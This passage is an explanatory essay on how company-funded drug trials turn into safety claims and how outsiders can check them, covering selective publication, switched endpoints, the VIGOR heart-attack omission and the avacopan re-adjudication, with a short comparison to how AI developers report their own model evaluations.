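# Independent reanalysis of company trial data, public trust, and the checking of AI developers' safety claims

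## How a company trial becomes a safety claim, and who can check it

A company that wants to sell a new medicine must first show in clinical trials that the medicine works and is acceptably safe. A clinical trial is an experiment in which some volunteers receive the new treatment, others receive an older treatment or a placebo (a dummy pill), and researchers compare the outcomes. The company or body that pays for a trial is its sponsor, and it usually controls the data. The sponsor uses the results to make safety claims, which are public statements that its product is safe, or safe enough, for a stated use. Outsiders who doubt a claim can sometimes obtain the data and analyse them again, which is called a reanalysis. Reanalyses of medical trials have occasionally contradicted what the company published. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) also make safety claims that rest largely on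 their own tests, so the experience in medicine is relevant to how outsiders might check those claims.

The party with the most to gain from a good result often designs the study, holds the data and writes the report, while readers see only a summary. In *Collaboration between academics and industry in clinical trials*, Rasmussen, Bero and colleagues (2018) examined 200 trials that companies had paid for in full, nearly all of them from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the *Lancet* or *JAMA*. Every paper had at least one academic author, but the company helped to design 92% of the trials, analyse the data from 73% and report 87%. Academics helped to report 99% of the trials but to analyse only 40%. They did everything without the company or a hired contractor in just eight of the 200 trials. These figures rest on what the papers disclosed and probably understate the company's part.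 Of the 80 lead academic authors who answered a survey, ten described work on the analysis or the report by a company or contractor employee whom the paper did not name. Most of those who answered still thought the collaboration was beneficial.

### From protocol to advertisement

A hypothetical company has a new blood thinner. Blood thinners prevent dangerous clots but also cause bleeding, and the company hopes to claim that its tablet causes less bleeding than the standard one. It plans a trial in which doctors at a hundred hospitals will follow 2,000 patients for six months, with 1,000 on each drug.

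The protocol, the plan of the trial, sets out who may enter, what they will take and what the staff will measure. It also names the primary endpoint, the outcome that the sponsor chooses in advance as the main test of the treatment. In this trial it is a major bleed within six months, and the protocol defines "major". A separate document, the statistical analysis plan, sets out how the statisticians will analyse the data, and they should finalise it before anyone sees results. Company staff, their academic advisers and an ethics committee read the protocol. Regulators may also have a large say in it, though readers seldom learn this. In a survey by Rasmussen and colleagues, ten lead authors said that a drug regulator had had the main say over the comparison drug, the outcome or the design, but only two of their ten papers mentioned any such input.

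A computer then randomly assigns each patient to one of the two drugs. This randomisation makes the groups alike in everything except the drug, apart from chance differences. Blinding keeps the assignment hidden. The tablets look the same, and the patients, their doctors and the company's trial team don't know who takes which. The few people who hold the code can tell, and in many large trials so can a committee of outside experts who watch for harm during the trial.

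When a patient comes in with a bleed, the hospital treats it and records it in the patient's medical record. Trial staff copy the relevant facts onto a case report form, which records what happened to one participant. The hospital sees the whole record, while the company works from the form but can send monitors to compare it with the record.

Some outcomes need judgement. A patient's blood count may have dropped because of a bleed or an operation the week before. In a step called adjudication, a panel of specialists reviews a file on each suspected bleed and decides whether the event meets the protocol's definition. The file contains scans, laboratory results and notes, but not the name of the drug. The panel sees more detail than almost anyone else, but only on the cases that the hospitals flagged.

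Meanwhile, data managers follow up on missing and contradictory entries. When they have finished, the company declares database lock, after which nobody may change the data. Unblinding, when the statisticians learn which patients received which drug, should happen only after the lock. This order matters because someone who knows the treatment and can still alter an entry or reopen a judgement can change the result, intentionally or not.

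Statisticians at the company or its contractor run their programs on the individual patient data, the records of each participant. The company writes up the outcome in a clinical study report, a long technical account for regulators. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* explains that, under the international guideline, the report contains the protocol, the statistical analysis plan, summary results on all outcomes and listings of individual patients, though not necessarily in a form that a computer can analyse. Researchers reviewing the influenza drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) received 16 of these reports from the European regulator, totalling 25,453 pages, or roughly 1,600 pages each, according to *Open data 5 years on*.

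The journal article condenses this into perhaps ten pages. Academics are usually listed as authors, but how much of the data they have seen varies. In 144 of the 200 papers that Rasmussen and colleagues read, some or all of the authors declared access to the data. Only nine of those 144 papers specified what kind of data, and two of the nine specified raw data. The marketing department then takes a sentence from the article for an advertisement, such as "fewer major bleeds than standard treatment". Most doctors will see that sentence or the article's abstract, and most patients will see neither.

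### What the numbers mean

Suppose 60 of the 1,000 patients on the standard drug had a major bleed (6.0%), against 40 of the 1,000 on the new one (4.0%). The difference is 2 percentage points in the new drug's favour. Some of it could be luck, since randomisation may have put a few more fragile patients in one group. The p-value, about 0.04 here, is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two drugs caused bleeding equally often. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. People often misread a p-value of 0.04 as a 4% chance that the drugs are equal.

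A confidence interval is more informative because it gives a range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well. The usual 95% interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in 95 of every 100 repeated trials. In this trial, the interval runs from 3.9 points fewer bleeds to 0.1 points fewer. Because the whole range favours the company's drug, the company can claim superiority, meaning that its drug causes fewer major bleeds.

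Non-inferiority is a weaker claim. It means that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a margin that the protocol fixes in advance. Sponsors often settle for it when their product has another advantage, such as needing fewer blood tests. If the margin is 2 percentage points, the company succeeds as long as the unfavourable end of the interval stays below 2 points more major bleeds. If the old drug's rate is 6%, the trial therefore only has to rule out an increase of a third or more.

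Now suppose that the panel wrongly classed two bleeds on the new drug as minor, so the true count is 42, not 40. The p-value rises to 0.07, and the interval runs from 3.7 points fewer bleeds to 0.1 points more. Non-inferiority still holds easily, but correcting two judgements among 2,000 patients means the company can no longer claim superiority in its advertisement.

### Four kinds of check

Whether an outsider would find those two patients depends on which check they run. The easiest is to rerun the company's own analysis on the company's own dataset. This can expose programming mistakes, arithmetic errors and published figures that do not match the data. In the example, it would expose nothing. The checker would count 60 bleeds and 40 bleeds, get the same p-value of 0.04 and report that the result reproduces.

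A checker can also keep the dataset but analyse it differently. Perhaps the company counted bleeds only while patients were still taking their tablets, and the difference between groups shrinks once the count includes people who had stopped. The company may also have filled in missing results in a way that favoured its product, or emphasised an outcome that was not the primary endpoint in the protocol. Reanalysis can reveal that a conclusion depends on one debatable decision, or that the sponsor stressed the results it liked. It can also introduce new errors. Eichler, Abadie and colleagues (2012), writing as European drug regulators in *Open Clinical Trial Data for All?*, pointed out that outsiders, too, may analyse a dataset many times and publish the most striking result. They wanted independent analyses to face as much scrutiny as the sponsors' own. This risk is one reason careful reanalysts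 write down a plan before opening the data.

Someone could find the misclassified bleeds only by judging the raw records again, using the case report forms, the adjudication files or, best of all, the hospital notes. Re-judging can find events that staff miscoded, events in the notes that were never copied to the form, and signs that someone knew too early which treatment a patient was getting, but it can't recover an event that no one wrote down. It requires clinicians as well as statisticians, a lot of time, and access to documents that contain private medical details.

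All of these count as reanalysis, because nobody collects new data. Replication means running a new trial with new patients to test the earlier finding. It is the best protection against a fluke, and against a result that held only for the particular patients or hospitals of the first trial. If the original data were false, a replication may also fail to find the reported effect, but it cannot explain why. Two honest, competent trials can disagree by chance, so a failed replication does not prove that the first trial was in error, and the first trial's records may have been sloppy even if a replication succeeds. Replication is also by far the most expensive check, and patients may be taking the drug for years before the results are known.

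### What peer reviewers and regulators see

Peer reviewers are researchers who assess a manuscript for a journal before publication. They mostly work from what the authors and sponsor choose to give them, though readers tend to take their approval as a sign that somebody has checked the data. *Experts recommend increased visibility for regulatory analysis of primary clinical trial data* (Craven, 2025) describes an article in which cancer researchers in Beijing compared published trials of three cancer drugs with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) findings from the underlying data.

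The FDA saw signs that patients without a BRCA variant might do worse on olaparib, a prostate cancer treatment, and restricted approval to patients with the variant. According to the Beijing group, no reader could have seen these signs in the published paper. For sotorasib, the agency found that more patients had dropped out of one group than the other, that hospital doctors' readings of scans favoured the new drug, and that the company had prompted re-readings that changed interim results. The papers had reported the early dropout but not the other problems. For ciltacabtagene autoleucel, a cell therapy, the FDA raised concerns about early deaths that the published results had not made clear.

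The Beijing researchers regard this as a pattern. However, their examples come from the FDA's public advisory committee meetings, and the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim told Craven that the agency has held those for only 5 to 10% of new drug approvals. Three cases from such a small and probably contentious group show that peer review can miss something serious, but not how often it does.

The FDA could notice because it asks companies for patient-level data. In interviews for *Strategies for obtaining unpublished drug trial data*, one researcher praised the agency because it will "perform its own analyses on the company's data", including analyses that handle patients who drop out in different ways. FDA auditors also visit some of the trial sites to check the records. According to an account from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, the auditors check randomisation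 and blinding and review deaths and other serious events patient by patient.

*Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* reported in 2012 that the FDA requested patient-level data, whereas companies sent the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, mainly text and group totals from their own analyses. EMA (2022) still described its assessments as based mainly on clinical summaries and clinical study reports. When companies do send individual records, according to EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation*, they send them as PDF listings. An assessor can look up a single patient in such a listing but cannot readily recalculate the p-value.

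This is more a matter of habit than of law. EMA's *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation* notes that European regulators may already ask for the data under existing legislation, and Eichler and colleagues describe inspections of sponsors' data and analyses as routine. Since 2022 EMA has run a voluntary pilot in which companies submit analysable patient data. Psarelli's *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (2025) lists ten applications in the pilot as of June 2025. In an earlier survey, 83% of participants saw some added value for the assessment, but the pilot then covered five applications, all from volunteer companies, and the survey measured opinion rather than whether decisions changed.

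The gap may now narrow. In February, the Council of the EU (2026) set out a compromise text for a new medicines directive, which requires applicants to submit "supportive raw data" with the results of clinical studies. The EU published the directive on 3 December 2026, and most of the reform will apply from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), a notice from EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. How much European assessors gain will depend on the final wording, how EMA interprets "supportive", and whether national agencies can find enough statistical programmers. The pilot's participants already thought there were too few.

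### The corresponding documents in AI

AI developers also test their own products and report the results. They mainly use evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Each run can leave a transcript, the full record of the model's inputs, outputs and actions. The developer reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards in a system card. A transcript is the nearest thing in AI to a patient's record, and a system card resembles the sponsor's published account of a trial. Readers of a system card typically get rates, charts and a few excerpts, while the developer keeps most of the transcripts.

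## How errors and selective reporting enter company-funded studies

A company trial can be distorted at almost any step from the protocol to the advertisement, and most forms of distortion don't involve changing patients' records. Sponsors and their academic collaborators decide which trials to publish, which outcome to put first, what to compare the drug with and when to stop counting side effects. Journal articles rarely explain these decisions, but another document usually records them.

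### Unpublished trials and switched endpoints

A sponsor can leave an unfavourable trial unpublished. Even if every published article is accurate, a doctor who reads them all will think too well of the drug. Measuring the effect requires a full list of trials, which the FDA has. Companies must register with the agency every trial they intend to use in an application, specify in advance how they will analyse the data, and report the results of that analysis.

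For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues used the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. They searched for a journal article on each trial and, when they found none, asked the company, eventually by certified letter. They then compared the FDA's judgment on the primary endpoint with the result that the article presented first.

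The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. Of the 36 trials it judged negative or questionable, 22 went unpublished, 11 appeared in articles that in the researchers' opinion conveyed a positive result, and three were reported as unsuccessful. In the journals, 94% of the 51 published trials appeared favourable, while the FDA judged 51% of all the trials favourable. The researchers excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so a few of the "unpublished" trials may have appeared in combined papers.

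Turner and colleagues also compared effect sizes. An effect size here is the difference between the average results on drug and placebo, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely patients' scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The overall effect size was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journal articles, about a third higher, and the inflation for individual drugs ranged from 11% to 69%. In the FDA's data, the trials that reached a journal averaged 0.37. By a rough calculation, then, the missing trials explain a little over half of the inflation, and the reporting of the published ones explains the rest. Each of the 12 drugs still did better than placebo when they pooled its trials.

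The 11 misleading articles had switched endpoints. In each case the drug had failed on the primary endpoint, and the article led with an outcome on which it did better. Nine of the articles omitted the original result, and two placed it below a more favourable one. Readers cannot tell that someone chose the significant finding afterwards. The protocol would reveal the switch, as would a public registry entry made before the trial began. An unpublished trial may appear only in the registry and the regulator's files. The FDA posts its reviews of approved drugs online, but doctors seldom look there. Joseph Ross of Yale suggested to Craven that the National Library of Medicine index the reviews so that an ordinary literature search would find them.

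Reporting has since improved. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the analysis for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013, covering 30 trials and 13,747 patients. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published openly as unsuccessful, compared with 11% for the older drugs, a figure counted slightly differently from the one in 2008. Six remained unpublished, and two appeared only in a combined article with a positive message. Selective reporting inflated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. The inflation disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but the agency tends to approve the doses that succeeded, so this comparison excludes much of the missing evidence.

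Between the two groups of drugs, leading medical journals began refusing trials that had not been registered in advance, and a 2007 US law required many trials to be registered and their results posted. The researchers think these rules played a major part in the improvement, although lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants could have had the same effect. The sample is also small, and five of the six unpublished trials concerned a single drug, vilazodone, while the two newest drugs showed no reporting bias. Differences between companies may therefore account for some of the apparent improvement.

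### Comparators, doses and methods of analysis

A sponsor can favour its drug before any patient enrols through its choice of comparator and dose. A drug may beat a placebo or an outdated treatment without being any better than what doctors now prescribe. Andreas Lundh, a Danish doctor who studies industry funding, told ScienceNordic that companies sometimes test a new drug against an older one that is no longer the standard treatment. A sponsor can also make a rival drug look weak by testing it at too low a dose, or toxic by testing it at too high a dose. The published trial article normally states the comparator and dose, but readers may not recognise that these favour the sponsor's drug. Treatment guidelines from the period and the rival drug's approved label show whether the comparison was fair. The protocol or letters from regulators may show why the sponsor chose it, and the reason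 may be innocent, such as a regulator's request.

The choice of analysis is harder to see. Two of the unsuccessful trials in the 2022 study tested the antidepressant desvenlafaxine. Many patients drop out of such trials, so statisticians have to make assumptions about how they would have fared. The plan was to use each dropout's last recorded score as the final score. The article combining the two trials instead used a model that estimates missing scores from patterns in the collected data, and with this method the drug beat placebo. The individual trials' disappointing results did not appear until the fifth page of the article's results section. When Turner and colleagues pooled the two trials using the planned method, they got an effect size of only 0.10 and a p-value of 0.27.

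Many statisticians prefer the substitute method, and in 2008 Turner's group had itself cautioned that the method agreed with the FDA is not necessarily the best one. But an author who chooses between two defensible methods after seeing the data can choose the one that gives the more favorable result. Readers will not know there was a choice unless they can see a statistical analysis plan dated before unblinding.

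### The arithmetic of repeated testing

Suppose that a drug does nothing. A single test at the usual 5% threshold has a 95% chance of correctly finding no effect. If an analyst runs k independent tests, the chance that every one of them finds no effect is 0.95 multiplied by itself k times, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^k

The chance of at least one false positive is 23% for five tests, 40% for ten and 64% for 20. Half of these false positives would favour the placebo. The chance of at least one that favours the drug is 1 − 0.975^k for k tests, which gives 22% for ten tests and 40% for 20.

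The formula fits separate trials with separate patients well. A company that ran 20 trials of a useless drug would have a fair chance of getting at least one apparent success, and could publish only that. In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal, later a co-author of the 2008 antidepressant study, coined the term "file drawer problem" for the tendency of unsuccessful studies to go unpublished and stay in researchers' drawers. The same reasoning applies to an AI developer that runs many tests and reports only the best score.

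Repeated analyses of one dataset follow the formula only loosely because they share the same patients. If chance has put a few people who were about to recover into the drug group, the drug will tend to look good on every depression questionnaire, in week seven as well as week eight, and however the statistician handles dropouts. Because the tests tend to agree, extra tests add less risk of a false positive than the formula implies. Ten analyses that always agreed would produce a false positive 5% of the time, the same as one analysis. In a common intermediate case, a team that tests its accumulating data at five evenly spaced points has about a 14% chance of a false positive, compared with 23% for five independent tests.

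Readers usually cannot know the true risk of a false positive in a published trial, because they do not know how many analyses the authors ran. Even the number of tests can understate that risk. An analyst who looks through the data, notices a promising pattern and runs one test on it takes much the same risk as someone who tests every pattern. If the sponsor fixes the primary endpoint and the method of analysis in advance, the problem is removed for the main result, because there is only one test to count.

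### Harms that disappear

A doctor describes a side effect in free text on the case report form, and someone later codes it as a standard term. A mild term can hide a serious event. In Study 329, an antidepressant trial in teenagers, the company coded suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability". Splitting similar events among many terms can also hide them. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 patients on the hypothetical new blood thinner have minor bleeds, and the coders divide these evenly among five terms. Each term then covers 0.6% of patients. If the article lists only side effects that reached 1%, its table omits all 30 bleeds. The case report forms contain the doctors' own words, and the patient listings in the clinical study report may contain them too.

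Published reports can also omit adverse events entirely. Turner and colleagues say they previously found that articles on the older antidepressants often reported serious adverse events incompletely and in ways that conflicted with the FDA's information. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, an article on ghostwriting in medicine, says that the published report of ADVANTAGE, Merck's trial of its painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx), omitted the deaths of some participants.

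The choice of cutoff date can also affect a trial's reported results. Celecoxib is a painkiller in the same class as rofecoxib, which companies developed to be gentler on the stomach than older painkillers. *Reporting bias in medical research* describes a trial in which the authors reported fewer ulcers with celecoxib than with older painkillers after six months. They already had results for the full 12 months, which showed no advantage.

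### The missing heart attacks in VIGOR

A long dispute over a cut-off date followed VIGOR, a trial in which Merck compared rofecoxib with an older painkiller, naproxen. The trial involved 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and was designed mainly to compare the drugs' harm to the stomach and gut. Rofecoxib roughly halved serious stomach and gut events, but patients taking it had more heart attacks. The article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in November 2000 presented the difference in heart attacks as a benefit of naproxen.

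The article gave percentages that corresponded to 17 heart attacks among patients taking rofecoxib and four among those taking naproxen. It left out three more, all in the rofecoxib group. The journal's editors, Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen (2005), described the omission in *Expression of Concern*, a notice that warns readers of doubts about a paper. They calculated that the three cases raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.00, with a wide confidence interval for both figures.

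The omission mattered more for patients who had no medical reason to take aspirin, because all three missing heart attacks occurred in that group. Including them raised the group's count on rofecoxib from nine to 12, against four on the comparison drug. The article had distinguished these patients from those who needed aspirin for their hearts, and the editors called that distinction misleading. Even with the added cases, the confidence interval for the group's relative risk ran from 0.91 to 12.78, which just included equal risk. The full data therefore made rofecoxib look less safe for these patients but did not prove that it endangered them.

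Merck (2005) replied that the three cases came after the cut-off date in the trial's plan, that it had told the FDA about them in 2000, and that they did not materially change any conclusion. Thomas Schnitzer, one of the outside investigators, said in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Thought Leader* (2006) that the independent committee monitoring the trial had set the cut-off for heart events, that it differed by "two weeks or so" from the cut-off for stomach and gut events, and that a fourfold and a fivefold risk are essentially the same. The editors' tables suggest a longer gap. The larger count includes 383 more patient-years of follow-up on rofecoxib, and some 4,000 patients would need at least a month to accumulate that much, although the editors had to estimate the earlier total.

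The editors also had evidence from a memo that emerged in a lawsuit. It showed that at least two authors knew of the extra heart attacks four and a half months before publication, while they could still revise the article. A computer disk showed that someone had deleted other heart data from the manuscript two days before submission. Schnitzer said that the deleted table was empty, and that the investigators outside Merck learned of the three cases only six months after publication.

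A fixed cut-off date is good practice because it prevents anyone from ending the count when the results suit them. But it does not explain why authors who knew of further heart attacks left them out of the text of a safety study. A plan that counts stomach bleeds for longer than heart attacks will also tend to make a drug that causes fewer stomach bleeds look safer than it is.

The plan would have shown the two dates, and the missing cases were in the FDA's file. In February 2001, the agency posted a review listing 20 heart attacks, according to a timeline in CMAJ, the Canadian Medical Association's journal. The *New England Journal*'s editors knew of the cases that year but assumed the cases had come too late for the article. James Wright, whom law firms suing Merck had retained as an expert witness, told CMAJ that the *New England Journal* should have reacted then. Merck withdrew rofecoxib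 in September 2004, after another trial found that it doubled the risk of heart attack and stroke.

### Favourable conclusions and hidden authors

Authors can report every number correctly and still draw too favorable a conclusion, which researchers call spin. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* found spin in 14% of the cardiovascular trials it examined that had no significant result on the primary endpoint, and it cites another study that found spin in 57% of abstracts. Differences in how strictly the judges defined spin probably explain part of the gap. A careful reader can detect spin without confidential documents by comparing the abstract with the main result, but many doctors read only the abstract.

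Industry funding may affect a study's conclusions even where it does not inflate the results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments on cholesterol-lowering drugs, found larger benefits in the studies without industry sponsorship. Yet 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies reached conclusions favouring the statin, compared with 21 of 28 others. With so few studies, that difference could be due to chance.

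Undisclosed company authorship misleads readers about who chose what to emphasise, even though it doesn't change the data. Jeffrey Lisse, the academic listed as first author of the ADVANTAGE article, later said that "the initial paper was written at Merck" and that the company then sent it to him for editing. When a reporter asked about one patient's death, he said he had relied on the heart data presented to him. The drafts, contracts and emails that show who did the work tend to become public only through lawsuits. The current reporting standard for trials, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, recommends that authors state exactly what the funder did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, but readers still have to trust that statement.

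### Does company money cause the difference?

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues, pooled 75 papers that had compared company-funded studies of drugs and devices with other studies. In the review, company-funded studies were 27% more likely to find the product effective and 34% more likely to reach a favourable conclusion, and their conclusions matched their results less often. The four papers on harms were consistent with anything from a third fewer favourable results in company-funded studies to almost three times as many. A journal version by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues uses the same literature search, which ended in 2015.

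In the University of Sydney's *Pharma funding biases results of drug trials* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, overstated its findings by calling it "definitive evidence" that industry funding biases results. The studies differed in much besides their funding. Companies may fund drugs that already look promising, while public funders take on more doubtful questions, and an honest trial of a better drug will more often succeed. Lundh's group found no difference between company-funded and other studies in randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and company-funded studies did better on blinding. The reviewers inferred a bias that the standard checklists miss, but differences in what the studies tested could produce the same pattern.

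*The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* reported that 85% of industry-funded trials of biologics, which are drugs made from living cells, had a positive primary endpoint, compared with 67% of other trials. The gap narrowed and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers separately analyzed trials that compared the biologic with an active drug and those that compared it with a placebo or no treatment, but each analysis also included fewer trials.

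A better method compares trials of the same treatment for the same condition. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies of this type, with 2,725 trials. Treatment effects were 5% larger on average in commercially funded trials, a difference that chance could easily explain. But where the funder was likely to have influenced the trial, the effect was 12% larger, with an interval from 3% to 21%. *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials* (Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues) reports preliminary figures from a larger project, which put the exaggeration for commercial funding in general at 10%.

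These results suggest that a funder's control over a trial matters more than its money, but they cannot establish how large the total bias is. Comparing similar trials removes the advantage a sponsor gains by choosing a comparator that is easy to beat, and it leaves out most unpublished trials.

### Error, judgement and the taste for positive results

Many distortions occur without bad intent. Staff mistype entries and statisticians misdescribe their methods. In 2006 Merck found that it had misdescribed a statistical test in APPROVe, the trial that had led it to withdraw rofecoxib, and reported the error to the journal and to regulators (Merck, 2006). Finding and correcting a mistake is some evidence of good faith, but this one had also favored the company. The original article said that the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months. After the correction, the journal's statistical consultant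 concluded that the data could not show that shorter courses were safe, according to NEJM Clinician.

Other cases depend on judgement. Competent specialists disagree over whether a patient met an endpoint, as do statisticians over how to account for patients who dropped out. Such disagreements become suspicious when someone who knows which treatment each patient received resolves them in the sponsor's favour. This is the issue in the trial of avacopan, a drug for inflamed blood vessels.

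Journals share responsibility for the missing trials. Editors and reviewers prefer positive results, and researchers who expect a rejection may never write up an unsuccessful trial. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the 22 unsuccessful antidepressant trials or journals had rejected them. They argued that companies with ample money and staff owed the volunteers a public explanation. Some journals now accept studies based on their question and method, before anyone knows the results. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few were major medical journals.

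Universities, hospitals and public funders also leave trials unreported, and academics with no product to sell still have careers to protect. The 2022 antidepressant study cites evidence of the same bias in research on non-drug treatments and in the social, biological and physical sciences.

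## A worked case: the avacopan trial

Avacopan, sold as Tavneos, treats ANCA-associated vasculitis, a group of rare diseases in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels and can destroy the kidneys and lungs. ChemoCentryx, a small American company, developed the drug. The FDA approved it in October 2021 based on a single large trial, ADVOCATE, and Amgen bought ChemoCentryx a year later. On 27 April 2026 the FDA's drug centre proposed to withdraw the approval. The FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026) says that ChemoCentryx staff who knew which treatment each patient had received manipulated the main result, and that the company's application contained untrue statements about it. Amgen rejects both charges but has confirmed most of the underlying events. The two sides mainly disagree about whether those events amount to manipulation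 and whether the trial can still count as evidence.

### What the trial had to show

The standard treatment combines a drug that suppresses the immune system, either rituximab or cyclophosphamide, with steroids such as prednisone. Steroids work, but they can cause diabetes, fractures and depression, so doctors want to use less of them. In ADVOCATE, all 331 patients received rituximab or cyclophosphamide. Half also took avacopan, and half took prednisone in gradually falling doses. One patient turned out to have no clear diagnosis, which left 166 on avacopan and 164 on prednisone.

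Doctors scored each patient's disease activity, with zero meaning no sign of active vasculitis. Patients were in remission at week 26 if they scored zero and had taken no steroids for vasculitis in the previous four weeks. Sustained remission meant remission at weeks 26 and 52, with no relapse in between. Patients not assessed within the permitted period counted as failures. Steroids for another complaint, such as gout, did not rule out remission, so a blinded adjudication committee had to decide, for example, whether a patient's sore joints came from gout or from vasculitis.

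ChemoCentryx originally wanted to show only that avacopan was non-inferior to prednisone at week 52. In 2016, the FDA told the company it would not consider approval unless avacopan proved superior. Every patient was taking a powerful second drug, so the two groups might have done equally well even if avacopan contributed little.

### Fifteen days in November 2019

The FDA's notice (Federal Register, 2026) reconstructs the events from emails and files that Amgen handed over. On 5 November 2019 Medpace, the contractor that managed the data, completed its final checks, locked the database and unblinded it. The company's plan allowed a few named employees to see the unblinded results for a quality check. One was the chief medical officer, Pirow Bekker, who received the main results on 8 November. The trial had failed its crucial test, superiority at week 52, with a two-sided p-value of 0.1025.

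The next day Bekker asked the director of biostatistics, Huibin Yue, to verify the figures urgently. "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here," he wrote. Medpace compared the committee's decisions in the database with the paper forms and found no discrepancies. By 12 November a consultant statistician had confirmed the analysis.

That same day Yue searched the unblinded data for patients with a disease score of zero and recent steroid use whom the committee had judged not to be in remission. He and Bekker also checked how the analysis had treated missed and unscheduled visits. They picked out nine patients, six on avacopan and three on prednisone. On 13 November, before anyone had rejudged these cases, Yue asked the consultant to recalculate the p-value as if five of the six avacopan patients had achieved sustained remission and none of the three prednisone patients had. The consultant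 replied that the result would be significant.

Medpace then sent the nine files to David Jayne, the chair of the adjudication committee, who did not know which treatment each patient had received. He reclassified five of the six avacopan patients as being in sustained remission. He also changed the results of all three prednisone patients, but only for week 26. Their week 52 results could not change, because two had left the trial early and the third had taken too many steroids. Medpace locked the database again on 20 November, and the new p-value was 0.0132.

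Changing five patients' results raised the avacopan group's rate of sustained remission from 104/166 (62.7%) to 109/166 (65.7%), while the prednisone group stayed at 90/164 (54.9%). The gap grew from 7.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The company's official estimates, 8.4 and 12.5 points, differ because the planned analysis adjusted for the type of patient. In a simple test without that adjustment, the p-value falls from about 0.15 to 0.045. If four patients' results had changed instead of five, it would have been about 0.06.

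### Why a blinded judge was not enough

ChemoCentryx finalised its statistical analysis plan on 28 October 2019, a week before unblinding. The plan did not help here, because the data changed while the endpoint and method stayed the same.

Amgen (2026) argues that the changes corrected real errors. By its account, the committee had wrongly failed six patients for taking steroids that the rules allowed. In three cases the committee had overlooked an unscheduled visit that should have counted, and in one someone had entered the wrong result. One patient falls into two of these groups, making nine in total. Medpace had flagged four of the nine in October 2019, when everyone was still blinded, so at least some of the doubts predated the disappointing result. Bekker had agreed that these four could count as being in remission, but nobody sent their cases back to the committee.

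But a set of corrections can mislead even if each one is right. Suppose a committee misjudges 16 patients in a trial of this size. In each group, it wrongly counts four patients as in remission and four others as not in remission. These errors cancel out, so correcting all 16 leaves the gap between the groups unchanged. If someone who knows the treatments corrects only the four avacopan patients wrongly counted as not in remission, the gap widens by 2.4 percentage points. A blinded judge who sees only those four files will approve every correction and never learn about the other 12 errors.

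Yue's search could find patients wrongly judged to be failures, but not those wrongly judged to be in remission. Jayne also received a table that directed him to the relevant facts in each case. Putman (2026), a rheumatologist who prescribes the drug, writes in *Re-Adjudicating Avacopan* that, as far as he knows, all parties agree Jayne was blinded and acted in good faith. Blinding and good faith protect his individual decisions from bias, but not the choice of which patients he judged.

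The files also show how hard it is to separate an honest second look from a motivated one. At a blinded meeting in October, Bekker listed one avacopan patient as a non-responder because nobody could assess the response at week 26. After unblinding, he and Yue decided that the committee had misapplied the rule on missing data to this patient. Specialists who later reviewed the case for Amgen agreed that the patient had achieved sustained remission. Bekker's second view may well have been correct, but he reached it only after the trial had failed.

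Two of the five changes that decided the result involved patients whom Medpace had flagged while everyone was blinded. If the committee had made only those two changes, avacopan would have had 106 successes and a lead of 9.0 points, with a p-value of about 0.10 in the simple test.

The FDA and Amgen also disagree about whether the trial's rules allowed the changes. The FDA says the committee's charter barred new entries after database lock and allowed a second judgement only when a hospital had changed the underlying data. Amgen replies that the charter let the sponsor raise questions about the committee's decisions, and that the company had planned the unblinded quality check in advance. The charter's wording leaves some room for argument, but recalculating the p-value is harder to explain as quality control, because someone checking for accuracy does not need to know beforehand whether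 the corrections will make the trial succeed.

### How the first result stayed hidden

The FDA reran the company's analysis in 2021 and confirmed its figures, as Amgen points out. But the FDA used the data the company had submitted, so its rerun could not show that an earlier version had given a different answer.

The FDA's reviewers came close to discovering the problem. In December 2020 they asked when the company had unblinded the data, because they worried that it had settled the analysis plan after seeing results. ChemoCentryx answered that it had finalised the plan before "the freeze of the study database, which occurred on 20 November 2019". It did not mention the lock on 5 November. The clinical study report also gave only the later date and stated that the study team had remained blinded until the database was locked. By 20 November, Bekker had known the unblinded results for 12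 days. The report did disclose minor errors in a different score that staff had found after database lock, which makes it harder to explain the other omission as an oversight.

Amgen maintains that none of these statements was untrue and that no regulation required the company to say more. It adds that the trial's master file, which regulators could have inspected, recorded all nine changes. But an inspector would have needed a reason to look for them. Amgen does call it "unfortunate" that the application did not mention the changes, and says it would have handled the matter differently.

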